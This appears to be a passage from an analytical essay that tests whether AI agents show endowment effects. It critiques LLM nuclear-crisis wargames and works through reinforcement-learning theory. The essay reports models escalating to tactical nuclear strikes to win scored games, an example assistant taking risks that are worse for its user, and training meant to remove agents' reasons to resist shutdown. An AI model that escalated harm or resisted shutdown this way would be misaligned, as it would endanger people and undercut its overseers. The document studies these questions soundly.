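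The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options. Payne assigned each option a number, but the models read only the descriptions. Eight options are concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture (−5) to complete surrender (−95). "Return to Start Line" (0) returns all forces to their pre-crisis positions. The options above it include diplomatic and economic pressure, conventional war (up to 100), nuclear signalling (125), a tactical nuclear strike (450) and all-out nuclear war (1000). Two of the options are plainly compellent threats. In one (350), a state targets the rival's forces and demands withdrawal, and in the other (850), it targets major cities and demands surrender.

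Any action at 125 or above also had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming a more violent one, and only the side that took the action knew when this was an accident.

### How often threats worked

Across about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions, though losing sides sometimes became less violent. The mildest action the models took was "Return to Start Line", which they chose 45 times (6.9%).

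Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level (125 or above). They de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of 285 (27%) explicit conditional threats, of the form "if you do this, I will do that". GPT-5.2 issued 241 of those threats and Claude issued 34, with similar success rates.

These percentages are hard to interpret because Payne gives no comparable rate for turns that followed milder actions. If opponents also stepped down a quarter of the time when nobody had threatened them, the threats made no difference. Accidents, which occurred on 46 turns, also complicate the count because a side that an accident had pushed up the ladder might return to its intended level on the next turn whatever its rival did.

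Payne gives the de-escalation rate after actual nuclear strikes (450 or above) as 18% in the main text and 14% in an appendix. In the appendix table, opponents de-escalated after 1 of Claude's 12 strikes, 1 of Gemini's 9 and 2 of GPT-5.2's 7, or 4 of 28 in total. Five of 28 would be 18%, so the two figures may differ by a single case, though Payne does not explain the gap. The appendix figure is safer to use because it matches the counts for each model. With only 28 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 33%, so there is no good evidence that strikes worked less well than nuclear-level actions in general.

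Payne concludes that nuclear use worked more as compellence than as deterrence, because it gained territory but rarely made opponents back down. By Biddle's distinction, nuclear use here is closer to brute force, because the territory changed hands under the rules of the game, without the target deciding to surrender it. The counts also mix threats meant to stop an advance with demands for withdrawal, so they cannot be used to test whether deterrence and compellence have different thresholds.

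### What the score rewarded

On each turn, territory moved towards the side that had chosen the higher action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game. If neither side had reached that lead by a deadline, the side with more territory won. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so no deal could benefit both. Complete surrender ended the game.

Under these rules, a player who steps down the ladder generally loses ground, whatever the rival does. The threatened harm hardly counts, because nuclear strikes wear down both sides' forces but the score ignores ruined cities and dead civilians. For a player who cares only about winning, the thing demanded (x in the earlier notation) is worth as much as winning and the punishment (c) is small, so the player would refuse to yield with or without an endowment effect.

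The models clearly took into account what counted toward victory. GPT-5.2 called territory "the only victory metric" when explaining a nuclear strike, and Claude, with a lead of 3.98, wrote that it was close to total victory.

Payne suggests two other explanations for the lack of concessions. Training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Either could be true, though it is a little surprising that no model with a comfortable lead tried even a symbolic gesture. But because conceding means losing the game, the results cannot distinguish these explanations from the models simply playing to win.

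### GPT-5.2 and the deadline

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour far more than that of the other two models. The wins in the table exclude games between copies of the same model. The last two columns use Payne's ladder, on which 80 is a major conventional assault and 175 is the forward deployment of tactical nuclear weapons.

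| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Mean action, open-ended | Mean action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind and wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". It then ordered a tactical strike and won. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice (level 725 in one game and level 950 in the other).

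This fits prospect theory, which holds that people facing a certain loss tend to gamble. But people also tend to gamble when they are behind at the end of a contest in which second place is worth nothing, like the coach who is 15 points down in the 2025 framing experiment. Players in the mineral contest were told that the winner would take everything, so even a player with no reference point would gamble there.

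The games with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended games, which were about alliances and shifts in power. In one deadline scenario, the model was warned of an imminent nuclear attack and told that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, it was told that losing meant the end of its government. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Payne describes GPT-5.2 backing away from escalation in a version of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline. That version would be a better comparison, but it is missing from the list of open-ended scenarios.

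*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of what GPT-5.2 does without a score or a deadline. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, advised a named nuclear power in 76 crisis scenarios. Each question called for a single decision, with no opponent to play against. GPT-5.2 recommended no escalation in 36% of its answers, a nuclear threat in 15% and nuclear use in fewer than 0.01%. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised its combined rate of nuclear threats and use only from 12.8% to 17.0%.

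So a warning about national survival is not enough to make GPT-5.2 act as it did in Payne's deadline games. The rest of the difference could come from the winner-takes-all rule, from many turns of losing ground, or from leading a state instead of advising one. The benchmark has no option to concede, so it cannot show how strongly a model would resist giving something up. It does show that the role matters, since GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and use rose from 9.8% to 30.2% when it advised North Korea instead of the United States. This looks more like imitation of a particular government than a settled attitude to loss. GPT-5.2 also gave the same answer in all five runs of the same prompt for only 47% of the crisis prompts, which is a reason for caution about any pattern drawn from 21 games.

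### Rising and declining powers

Two of Payne's scenarios come closer to testing attachment. In each, a declining power defends its leading position against a rising power that wants to replace it. If both sides take the existing order as their reference point, the declining power faces a loss and the rising power a possible gain. Loss aversion alone then predicts that the rising power will be easier to stop. With the earlier numbers (x = 10 and λ = 2.25), an expected punishment of 7 would deter the rising power but not make the declining power give way.

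Claude escalated in both roles, calling the crisis "my decisive moment" as the rising power and writing that it could not risk appearing weak as the declining one. In one of these games, copies of Claude played both sides, so differences between models cannot explain the outcome. On the deciding turn, the rising side threatened the other's cities (850), while the declining side chose only the lesser nuclear threat (350) and lost. A single game proves little, but here the side defending its position held back more.

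This is only weak evidence against loss aversion. Even a loss-averse rising power would have pressed on if the expected punishment was below 4.44, and the scoring made the punishment small for anyone playing to win. A rising power might also regard leadership as already due to it, and so treat not getting it as a loss.

The briefings also make the comparison less clear. Payne designated State A as the aggressor in every game, including those in which it was the declining power. In one of these, Claude reasoned that "as the aggressor" it had to act before its position got worse. A model in that role was both defending its standing and seeking an advantage. Payne does not report separate escalation rates for rising and declining powers.

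Neither side really owned the disputed territory at the start, because the balance began at 0 or at −0.3, a slight disadvantage. A researcher could use this setting to test for the endowment effect by starting one side at +2 in some games and −2 in others, with the same briefing, and offering a settlement at 0 each time. An agent without a reference point would still have a reason to refuse at +2, because it is closer to winning. The score would therefore have to depend only on the final settlement and the damage done, so that moving from +2 to 0 lowered it exactly as much as moving from 0 to −2.

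### The models' own reasons

The models mostly wrote about credibility when they explained why they would not back down. Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of its games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. In the game against a copy of itself, Claude chose a campaign of multiple nuclear strikes after writing that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve".

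This is Schelling's argument from reputation, and it requires no special attachment to the territory. But the models' explanations partly repeat their prompts. In the alliance scenario, the models read that backing down would make allies reconsider their commitments, and the model playing the declining power read that backing down would set off challenges around the world.

Removing those sentences would be a simple check. If the models then began to make concessions, the appeals to credibility would have been contributing to their refusals. If they still refused, the next step would be to change the score. Attachment would become a serious candidate explanation only if they kept refusing after that.

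### Pressure to give up Greenland

In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) simulated American pressure on Denmark to give up Greenland, an autonomous territory within the Danish kingdom. Denmark clearly holds the island at the start of the simulation. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, took turns playing the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. Each game lasted five rounds, and each round every player chose one of eight actions, such as a cooperative offer, economic pressure, an appeal to an international institution or a concession.

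When the prompt presented an American takeover as a real possibility, the share of escalatory actions rose from 10.7% to 28.6%. A prompt that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought the share back to 10.9%. These figures pool all six roles, so they don't distinguish a United States that presses harder from a Denmark that resists harder. Adl and Williams do not report how often Denmark or Greenland conceded under pressure, which is the figure most relevant to how agents treat what they already hold. Their simplest theoretical model predicts that Denmark would give in if it stood alone, because the model assigns Denmark a payoff of 1 for accepting under pressure and 0 for resisting.

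The data also have serious problems, most of which Adl and Williams disclose. Of the 3,615 game files, they classify 1,160 as the output of a mock program that stood in for the models, and another 270 as uncertain. They class none of the 1,043 Danish and Chinese games as real, so they base their main tests on the English ones. But the English sample still seems to include the 317 English games they class as mock, which would make up about 12% of it. All 2,572 English files, with six roles and five rounds each, would give 77,160 actions. Subtracting the 23 actions they excluded for technical reasons leaves 77,137, exactly the size of their sample. The software also recorded a cooperative offer whenever a call to a model failed.

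These problems largely undermine one of the paper's main findings, that the United States sometimes acquired concessions peacefully. This happened in 58 of the 3,080 games without failed calls, but 49 of those 58 were in Danish or Chinese. In English it happened in 9 of 2,037 games, or 0.4%. Adl and Williams highlight a five-move sequence that DeepSeek repeated exactly in 32 of the successful games. At least 23 of those 32 were in Danish or Chinese, so the mock program may well have produced the sequence.

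The rise in escalation is more likely to remain in a cleaner analysis, because 2,185 of the English games appear to be real. The same files record what Denmark and Greenland did in every round, so a researcher should be able to count their concessions with and without the threat of a takeover. Testing whether possession itself made them resist would also require a reversed version in which the United States already held the island and Denmark demanded it, with equally strong legal claims on both sides.

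## Whether an agent that maximises reward over world states has a reference point

Language models learn from human writing, so any attachment they show to their holdings could be a copied human habit. In reinforcement-learning theory, this possibility can be excluded by considering an agent that only maximises reward. If that reward depends only on the state of the world, an optimal agent has no reference point and therefore no endowment effect. It may still refuse demands that seem minor, or behave as if losses weighed more than gains, because giving something up can change what happens to it later.

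### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement-learning researchers usually describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines one by five elements: the possible states of the world, the actions the agent can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a numerical reward for each such move, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 in the next period counts as 9 now. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there:

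value = expected (first reward + γ × second reward + γ² × third reward + …)

"Markov" means that the current state and action settle the probabilities of what comes next, however the agent got there. As Ding notes, when the states and actions are finite in number, at least one best policy looks only at the current state. An agent that follows it never needs to remember what it used to hold. Another best policy might use the past to break an exact tie, but the smallest improvement in either option would end the tie. (Options that an agent cannot rank at all behave differently.)

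Maximising reward over world states does not by itself rule out an endowment effect, because current holdings are part of the current state. The owner of a mug and the owner of a chocolate bar are in different states, and the best policy for each could be to keep what they have. Ding's definition lets the reward depend on the states both before and after a move, so a designer could penalise the agent for every item it gives up. A state-based agent is one whose reward depends only on the state it reaches, without comparing it to the state before.

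Suppose a state-based agent gets reward R(mug) if it finishes with a mug and R(chocolate) if it finishes with chocolate. Whether it starts with the mug or the chocolate, it can keep that item or swap it for the other, so it chooses between the same two rewards and finishes with the same item. It can't prefer keeping in both cases, because R(mug) would have to be both larger and smaller than R(chocolate).

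If state-based agents had the same preferences as the students in Knetsch's experiment who chose freely, about 56% of those given a mug would have kept it, and about 44% of those given chocolate would have kept that. But about nine in ten of the students given either item kept it.

The same reasoning explains the first row of the earlier table of thresholds, where deterrence and compellence need the same threat. A state-based agent must also give the same answer to both of Kahneman and Tversky's framing problems, because the final sums are the same.

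### Why selling and buying prices can still differ

An agent without a reference point can still have a small gap between its selling and buying prices, but not if it values money at face value. If such an agent values an item at 5, it will sell at any price above 5 and buy at any price below 5, so its willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP) are equal.

Now suppose that each extra unit of money matters less as the agent gets richer. A common way to write this is to make the utility of wealth its natural logarithm. Let the agent have wealth of 100, and let the item add 0.05 to its utility. An owner sells when the money makes up for the lost 0.05:

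ln(100 + WTA) = ln(100) + 0.05, so WTA = 100 × (e^0.05 − 1) = 5.13

A buyer pays up to the point where the lost money cancels the gain:

ln(100 − WTP) + 0.05 = ln(100), so WTP = 100 × (1 − e^−0.05) = 4.88

The gap of 0.25 is a wealth effect. An owner with the item and 100 in cash is slightly richer than a buyer with only the cash, so extra money is worth slightly less to the owner. The calculation does not compare the final state with an earlier one.

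Wealth effects of this kind are far too small to explain the human results. In the mug experiment with choosers, the median selling price was $7.12 and the median buying price was $2.87. An agent with logarithmic utility would name those prices only if its entire wealth were about $4.81. The choosers' prices are even harder to explain this way, because a chooser with 100 in cash who can have either the item or more money faces the same final states as the seller. A state-based chooser would therefore name the same price as the seller, 5.13, but human choosers named less than half the sellers' price.

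An ordinary wealth effect also cannot produce the reversed gap that Tak and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B. If extra money matters less to an agent as it gets richer, its selling price will be higher than its buying price. The gap would reverse only if each extra dollar were worth more to the agent than the one before.

### Subtracting a comparison value

Engineers often train agents on a reward minus some comparison value. In the two most common cases, the subtraction doesn't change which policy is best. So although the comparison value resembles a reference point, its use in training doesn't show that the agent has learned to think in gains and losses.

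The first case is reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards during training to guide an agent towards a distant goal. It can go badly wrong. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recalls a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist received extra reward for progress towards its goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds this to the reward for each move:

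extra reward = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 holds an item, and the potential is 10 while it holds the item and 0 otherwise. If it hands the item over, the extra reward is 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. If it keeps the item, the extra reward is 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 in each period, which adds up to a discounted total of −10 if it keeps the item for ever. If it keeps the item for one period and then gives it up, the total is −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10. The total is the same under every policy, so the extra reward does not make the agent averse to losing the item, and the choice between policies depends only on the original reward.

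The general proof works the same way. When the extra rewards along any path are added up, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the potential of the starting state. Bahrpeyma sets out the conditions: the potential must be bounded, and in a task that ends, it should be zero at the end (or at least not depend on the agent's last action). The potential may also change over time. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the terms still cancel if each state's potential is the same when the agent leaves as when it arrived. A comparison value that shifts with the agent's fortunes, as a person's reference point often does, would then not change what is best for the agent to do.

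Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other extra reward for moves between states can change the best policy in some environment. If the designer in the example kept the penalty of 10 for surrender but dropped the charge for keeping, the agent would demand 10 more than the item was otherwise worth. Weighting losses more heavily than gains also stops the extra rewards from cancelling out, since losing an item and getting it back would leave the agent with a net penalty.

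The second case is the baseline in policy-gradient training, a family of methods that includes much of the reinforcement learning applied to language models. The model tries an action, receives a reward, and shifts its probabilities towards actions that did well. The algorithm usually subtracts a baseline from the reward first, so an action that earns less than the baseline becomes less likely. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes a popular version in which the model writes several responses to one prompt and the baseline is their average reward.

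A small example shows why the baseline drops out. Suppose a model keeps or sells an item with equal probability, and keeping earns 10 while selling earns 8. Increasing one adjustable number makes keeping more likely. Each trial changes that number in proportion to the reward times a "score", which here is +0.5 for keeping and −0.5 for selling.

without a baseline: ½ × (10 × 0.5) + ½ × (8 × −0.5) = 0.5

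with a baseline of 9: ½ × (1 × 0.5) + ½ × (−1 × −0.5) = 0.5

The average push towards keeping is 0.5 with or without the baseline, and it would also be 0.5 with a baseline of 100. The score averages to zero over the model's own actions, so a constant multiplied by it also averages to zero. The baseline changes how much the push varies between trials. Without it, single trials push by +5 or −4, while with a baseline of 9, every trial pushes by +0.5.

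In practice the cancellation is not always exact. The software that generates a model's responses often differs slightly from the version in training, so engineers reweight each response by the ratio of its probabilities under the two versions, and they commonly cap extreme ratios. Han and Hu show that with capped ratios, adding a constant to every reward can change the direction of training, though a further correction restores the cancellation. Baselines can affect the outcome even without a cap. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports a model whose output became completely random when it was trained without a baseline, and cites earlier work in which the baseline determined where training ended up. Shaping can also affect the outcome. For simple learners it is equivalent to starting with different guesses about how good each state is, so an agent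 that stops learning early may still overrate states in which it holds something.

These side effects of imperfect training give no particular reason to expect an endowment effect. The baseline is an average over other attempts at the same prompt, which need not be related to what the agent owns. It also treats results above and below that average alike, whereas a human-style bias requires unequal weights as well as a reference value.

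### When the state records the past

The argument so far depends on what the state includes. If the state records a fact about the past, the reward can depend on that fact. For example, a designer can add a record of whether the agent began with the mug or the chocolate, then reward the agent for finishing with the same item. The reward is still formally a function of the state alone, but the agent will keep whichever item it began with.

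Researchers have built such records for practical reasons. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes rewards with a small memory that switches between a fixed number of settings as events occur. An agent might earn a reward of 1 for reaching an office only if it has not broken a decoration on the way. Two settings would be enough to record whether the agent started with a mug or a chocolate bar. A fixed number of settings cannot keep an unlimited count, so a reference point such as the average of everything the agent has held would need a larger memory.

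*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adds a running total, called the stock, to the state. Without discounting, the stock is a starting amount plus all the rewards so far. If the starting amount is −100, the final stock shows how far the agent finished above or below a target of 100. The agent can then pursue goals that depend on the target, for which a policy based on the ordinary state alone may be inadequate. In the video game Pong, the researchers could make a single trained agent reach various specified scores by changing its starting stock. Two copies of that agent in the same position on the screen can therefore play differently if they started with different stocks. This makes the starting stock much closer to a real reference point than shaping or a baseline is.

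Whether to call such an agent state-based is partly a matter of convention. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) deliberately considers only rewards over a given set of states, and notes that rewards based on history raise the question of whether the states must change as well. In this field the useful distinction is between a reward that depends on what the agent has now and one that also depends on what it had before, wherever the designer stores that information.

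In the standard description that Han and Hu give, a language model's state is the prompt plus every token the model has written so far, and the reward usually comes once, at the end, for the whole response. A sentence in the prompt such as "you have just received this mug" stays in the state throughout, so the mathematics allows the model to learn to value the mug more after reading it. Whether it does depends on the rewards it received in training and the habits it learned from its training text.

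### Switching costs and repeated demands

An agent can also act as though it had a reference point when its reward contains none. The simplest cause is losing reward during a change. Suppose an agent runs a job on one server, which earns 1 per period, and could move it to another that earns 1.05. The job earns nothing during the one period it takes to move. With γ = 0.9, staying is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 and moving is worth 0.9 × 10.5 = 9.45, so the agent stays. If it had started on the better server, it would have stayed there too. An observer who didn't know about the lost period would see a strong preference for the status quo, since the agent moves only for an improvement of more than 11%.

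Repeated demands can have a larger effect. Suppose somebody demands 10 from an agent and threatens a single punishment of 30. If the matter ends there, the agent should pay, because 10 is less than 30. But if every payment brings the same demand in the next period, the cost of a policy of paying is:

10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100

If one refusal would end the demands, the agent does better to refuse and accept the punishment of 30, even without any loss aversion or attachment.

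The best choice depends on the agent's expectations and its discount factor. If each payment leads to another demand with probability q, paying costs 10 / (1 − 0.9q), which exceeds 30 when q is above about 74%. An agent with a discount factor below two-thirds would pay even if the demands were certain to continue, because it gives too little weight to later payments. If the other party could repeat the punishment in every period, refusing for ever would cost 300 and the agent should give in.

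Reputation alone does not make an agent favour what it already holds. If obeying one prohibition led to an endless series of further prohibitions, the agent would have the same reason to defy a threat meant to stop it taking an item as a threat meant to make it hand one over. The two cases differ if, as Schelling argued, observers see weakness in giving something up under pressure but not in never having taken it. If only surrender invites new demands, an expected punishment above 10 deters the agent from taking the item, but the punishment must exceed 100 to make the agent hand it over.

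The agent's reward still depends only on states, but the final states are no longer the same, because other parties' beliefs are part of the world. Surrendering and holding back both leave the agent without the item, and only surrendering leaves it with a reputation for giving in. A capable state-based agent might therefore appeal to credibility, as the models in Payne's nuclear crises did. An experimenter who measured only the agent's thresholds might instead conclude that ownership had multiplied the item's value by ten.

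### Agents that stop when they run out

An agent that can fail permanently can also behave as if it had a reference point. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that maximise total reward but must stop when their budget reaches zero. Such an agent has an incentive to protect its budget, because stopping means missing all future rewards. But it also has an incentive to take risks, because it cannot lose more than it has, so a very large loss is no worse for it than one that just exhausts its budget.

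In one of their examples, an AI assistant tries to satisfy a user, and its budget is the user's patience. A moderate answer pleases the user (+10) with probability 0.9 and otherwise annoys them (−20), for an average of 7. A very detailed answer pleases the user with probability 0.95 and otherwise infuriates them (−100), for an average of 4.5. With one answer left and a budget of 10, the assistant can lose only 10 in either case, so its own average is 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one. It therefore picks the detailed answer, which is worse for the user on average. With a budget above 50, it gives the moderate answer.

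The assistant's attitude to risk therefore depends on how much it has, even though its reward is an ordinary sum with no built-in preference about risk. This dependence is not a reference point, because an assistant with a budget of 40 acts the same whether the budget has just risen from 10 or fallen from 90.

Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, develops the idea furthest. The state is a single number S, the agent's distance from a catastrophe at zero. Zero is an absorbing state, so an agent that reaches it can never leave. In every period the agent chooses between a safe action that changes S by a fixed amount and a risky action that may raise or lower it. The reward is the change in S, with later rewards discounted by a factor β and a penalty for the catastrophe. Chen solved the model exactly for 495 combinations of settings,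 which fall into two broad types.

| | Growth example | Decline example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | +1 | −16 |
| Risky action | +24 (65%) or −30 (35%) | +30 (40%) or −50 (60%) |
| Average of the risky action | +5.1 | −18 |
| Better action for the immediate reward | Risky | Safe |
| Best policy close to catastrophe | Safe in the nearest 30 states | Risky in the nearest 16 states |

In the growth example, the risky action earns about five times as much as the safe one on average. But within 30 steps of the catastrophe, a single loss would end the agent's run, so it does better to take the safe action until it is out of range and gamble afterwards. Suppose an observer saw the agent choose a certain 1 over a gamble with a 65% chance of gaining 24 and a 35% chance of losing 30. If the observer assumed that these payoffs were all that mattered to the choice, they would infer a loss-aversion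 coefficient λ of at least 1.39.

In the decline example, the agent is heading for catastrophe whatever it does. Within 16 steps of catastrophe, the safe action leads there at once, while the risky action has a 40% chance of delaying it. The agent gambles because a later catastrophe counts for less. In prospect theory, people also play safe with gains and gamble with losses, but Chen's agent does both with one unchanging, risk-neutral reward.

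### Where the figure of 2.23 comes from

Chen also calculates something that resembles the coefficient λ. Let V(S) be the value of being at distance S under the best policy. Chen's loss sensitivity is the fall in V after a loss, divided by the rise in V after a win:

λ*(S) = (V(S) − V(after a loss)) / (V(after a win) − V(S))

In growth environments, this ratio settles to a constant, λ̄, as the agent gets further from the catastrophe. Far away, the best policy is always to take the risky action, and V approaches the value it would have if there were no catastrophe at all. The small remaining shortfall is the price of the danger. It shrinks by a constant factor z with every win, and grows by a factor of z^−r with every loss, where r is the size of a loss divided by the size of a win. Putting these factors into the ratio gives:

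λ̄ = (z^−r − 1) / (1 − z)

The value of z must also be consistent from one period to the next. Today's shortfall is the discounted average of tomorrow's, so with p as the probability of a win:

β × (p × z + (1 − p) × z^−r) = 1

With p = 0.65, β = 0.95 and r = 1.25, as in the growth example (where a loss of 30 is 1.25 times a win of 24), the equation becomes 0.6175z + 0.3325z^−1.25 = 1. At z = 0.60, the left side is 0.3705 + 0.6297 = 1.0002, so the solution is about 0.60. This makes z^−1.25 about 1.89 and λ̄ = 0.89 / 0.40, or about 2.23.

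That is close to Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 for people, but the match depends on the settings. When wins and losses are the same size, λ̄ is 1.55 at p = 0.55, 2.14 at p = 0.65 and 4.34 at p = 0.80. In its usual sense, λ compares a loss with an equal gain. When the sizes are unequal, some of the ratio reflects the larger loss, so even an agent with a linear V would have a λ* of 1.25 in the growth example.

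A more serious difference is that λ̄ describes a region where the agent does not behave as if it were loss-averse. V covers only future rewards, and far from the catastrophe it hardly changes with S, so λ̄ is a ratio of two very small numbers. With the growth settings, a loss of 30 at distance 300 reduces the agent's immediate reward by 30 and its future value by at most about 0.6. If Tak and colleagues offered this agent their coin tosses, they would find a λ very close to 1. Chen says that λ* is a ratio of slopes in the value function and should not be read as a direct estimate of the psychological parameter. Only the agent's caution close to the catastrophe looks like loss aversion.

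An agent can learn these patterns through ordinary reward learning, without knowing the rules in advance. Chen trained agents by Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how good each action has proved in each state and updates it by trial and error. After 500,000 practice runs, the learned values correlated with the exact ones at 0.980 in growth and 1.000 in decline, and the safe zone, the desperate gambling and a λ* above 1 all appeared. Adding random noise to the outcomes of the actions lowered λ̄ by less than 10%. The test used a table with one short row per state, so it is only suggestive about large neural networks.

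### What such an agent would do under a demand

Chen states that the endowment effect lies outside the model's scope, along with framing. The effect is out of scope because the agent has a quantity of one resource, with no separate items to own or swap, and its history doesn't matter. An agent at 25 that has fallen from 60 acts exactly like one that has climbed from 5, whereas a person might well treat the first position as a loss and the second as a gain. The apparent reference point in Chen's results is the location of the catastrophe, which doesn't move when the agent gains or loses resources.

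The model still applies to threats. Suppose the agent in the growth example has 25 units, and somebody demands 10 of them and will take 30 with a probability of 20% if it refuses. The agent loses 6 units on average by refusing and 10 by surrendering, so the simple rule that compares the value of what is demanded with the expected punishment tells it to refuse. But a loss of 30 would ruin the agent, and with Chen's penalty of 100 for catastrophe, surrender is the better choice.

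Now suppose the agent starts at 15 and can take 10 units under the same threat. It can stay at 15, or move to 25 with a 20% chance of catastrophe. The first agent faced the same outcomes, so this one also chooses 15. Being close to failure has made the agent easier to compel and easier to deter by the same amount, whereas an endowment effect would make it harder to compel than to deter.

A demand large enough to cause failure by itself has the opposite effect. If someone demands all 25 units from the agent that holds 25, surrender guarantees failure, so the agent should refuse if the threat leaves it any chance of surviving. It would then look strongly attached to its holdings. To tell this apart from real attachment, an experimenter could compare two agents with the same holdings and the same distance from failure, only one of which has had its holdings for long. If both refuse equally often,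 they are refusing because of what surrender would lead to, not because of past ownership.

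## Agents that keep what they have when options cannot be ranked

The state-based agent in the previous section could not favour its holdings, because it ranked every pair of outcomes using a single number for each outcome. An agent with incomplete preferences neither ranks some pairs nor treats them as equally good. If it also keeps what it has whenever it cannot rank the alternative, it will show status quo bias and an endowment effect without loss aversion.

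### A gap in preferences and a rule for filling it

A small bonus can reveal whether an agent is indifferent between two options or cannot rank them. In an example from *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023), an agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer one of them once a dollar is added to it. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap.

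Lacking a preference between two options does not by itself make an agent keep the one it has. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues train reinforcement-learning agents to have no preference between histories of different lengths, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. The training rewards the agents for choosing among the available lengths at random. Status quo bias requires a different rule, which the economist Truman Bewley proposed in *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986). Under his "inertia assumption", an agent accepts an alternative only if it prefers that alternative to the status quo.

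Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, built a general theory of choice around this idea, and Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, derived it from simpler axioms. Suppose the agent judges options by several criteria, and let uᵢ(y) be how well option y does on criterion i. An agent that holds x will switch to y only if:

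uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every criterion i

If several options pass this test, the agent takes the one with the highest total over all criteria. If it holds nothing, it skips the test and takes the available option with the highest total. No two options tie on every criterion, so each switch is an improvement on at least one criterion.

An observer can test for this rule without knowing the criteria. Masatlioglu and Ok proved that, with a finite number of options, an agent's choices fit the rule for some list of criteria exactly when they meet three conditions:

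- For any given holding, the agent chooses consistently from larger and smaller menus.
- If the agent would give up x for y, it would also choose y over x when it held neither. If it would pick y from a menu while holding something else, it would keep y if it already had it.
- A holding that the agent would give up for anything else on the menu has no influence on which of the other options it picks.

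For example, two agents might run jobs on servers and score each server for speed and security. Server A scores 8 for speed and 3 for security, and server B scores 4 and 6. The agent on A won't move to B because it would lose speed, and the agent on B won't move to A because it would lose security. Each keeps its server even though their criteria are identical and depend only on the state of the world. An agent with no server would choose A, because A's scores total 11 and B's total 10.

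The same rule produces a gap between selling and buying prices. If an item is worth $10 on one criterion and $4 on another, its owner will sell for no less than $10, while a buyer will pay no more than $4. Masatlioglu and Ok's more general model, which does not need a list of criteria, also allows status quo bias with no price gap. Neither version allows the result that Tak and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B, where the selling price was below the buying price.

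### Whether such an agent can be exploited

Critics argue that incomplete preferences make an agent lose something it values. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, studies arguments in which an otherwise rational agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which choices it would face. Thornley traces the version aimed at incomplete preferences to the philosopher Ruth Chang. Let A− be a slightly worse version of A, and let B be an option that the agent cannot rank against either.

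1. The agent can keep A or swap it for B. It does not prefer A to B, so it may swap.
2. It can then keep B or swap it for A−. It does not prefer B to A−, so it may swap again.
3. It ends with A−, although it could have kept A, which it prefers.

Thornley replies that the agent need not make both swaps. It can adopt a policy of never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. After swapping A for B it has turned down A, so it refuses A−. Since it does not prefer A− to B, keeping B is no worse by its own standards.

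Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against a preference if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and now faces B and C. The policy would require the agent to act against a preference only if B were worse than A, so that the policy ruled B out, and C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw a choice between two options worse than A would have kept A.

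An agent that follows the inertia rule does not need this policy, because it refuses the first swap. It accepts only swaps that leave it at least as well off on every criterion, so no series of swaps can lead it back to a worse version of something it gave up, although it can miss out on gains.

John Wentworth once defended agents of this kind. He argued that if nobody can exploit an agent with incomplete preferences, it behaves like a committee whose members each have complete preferences and a veto. The members correspond to the criteria in Masatlioglu and Ok's rule. Four years later, Wentworth and Lorell withdrew the defence in *Why Not Subagents?*, using the example of two people who share a pizza and must both agree to any change of topping.

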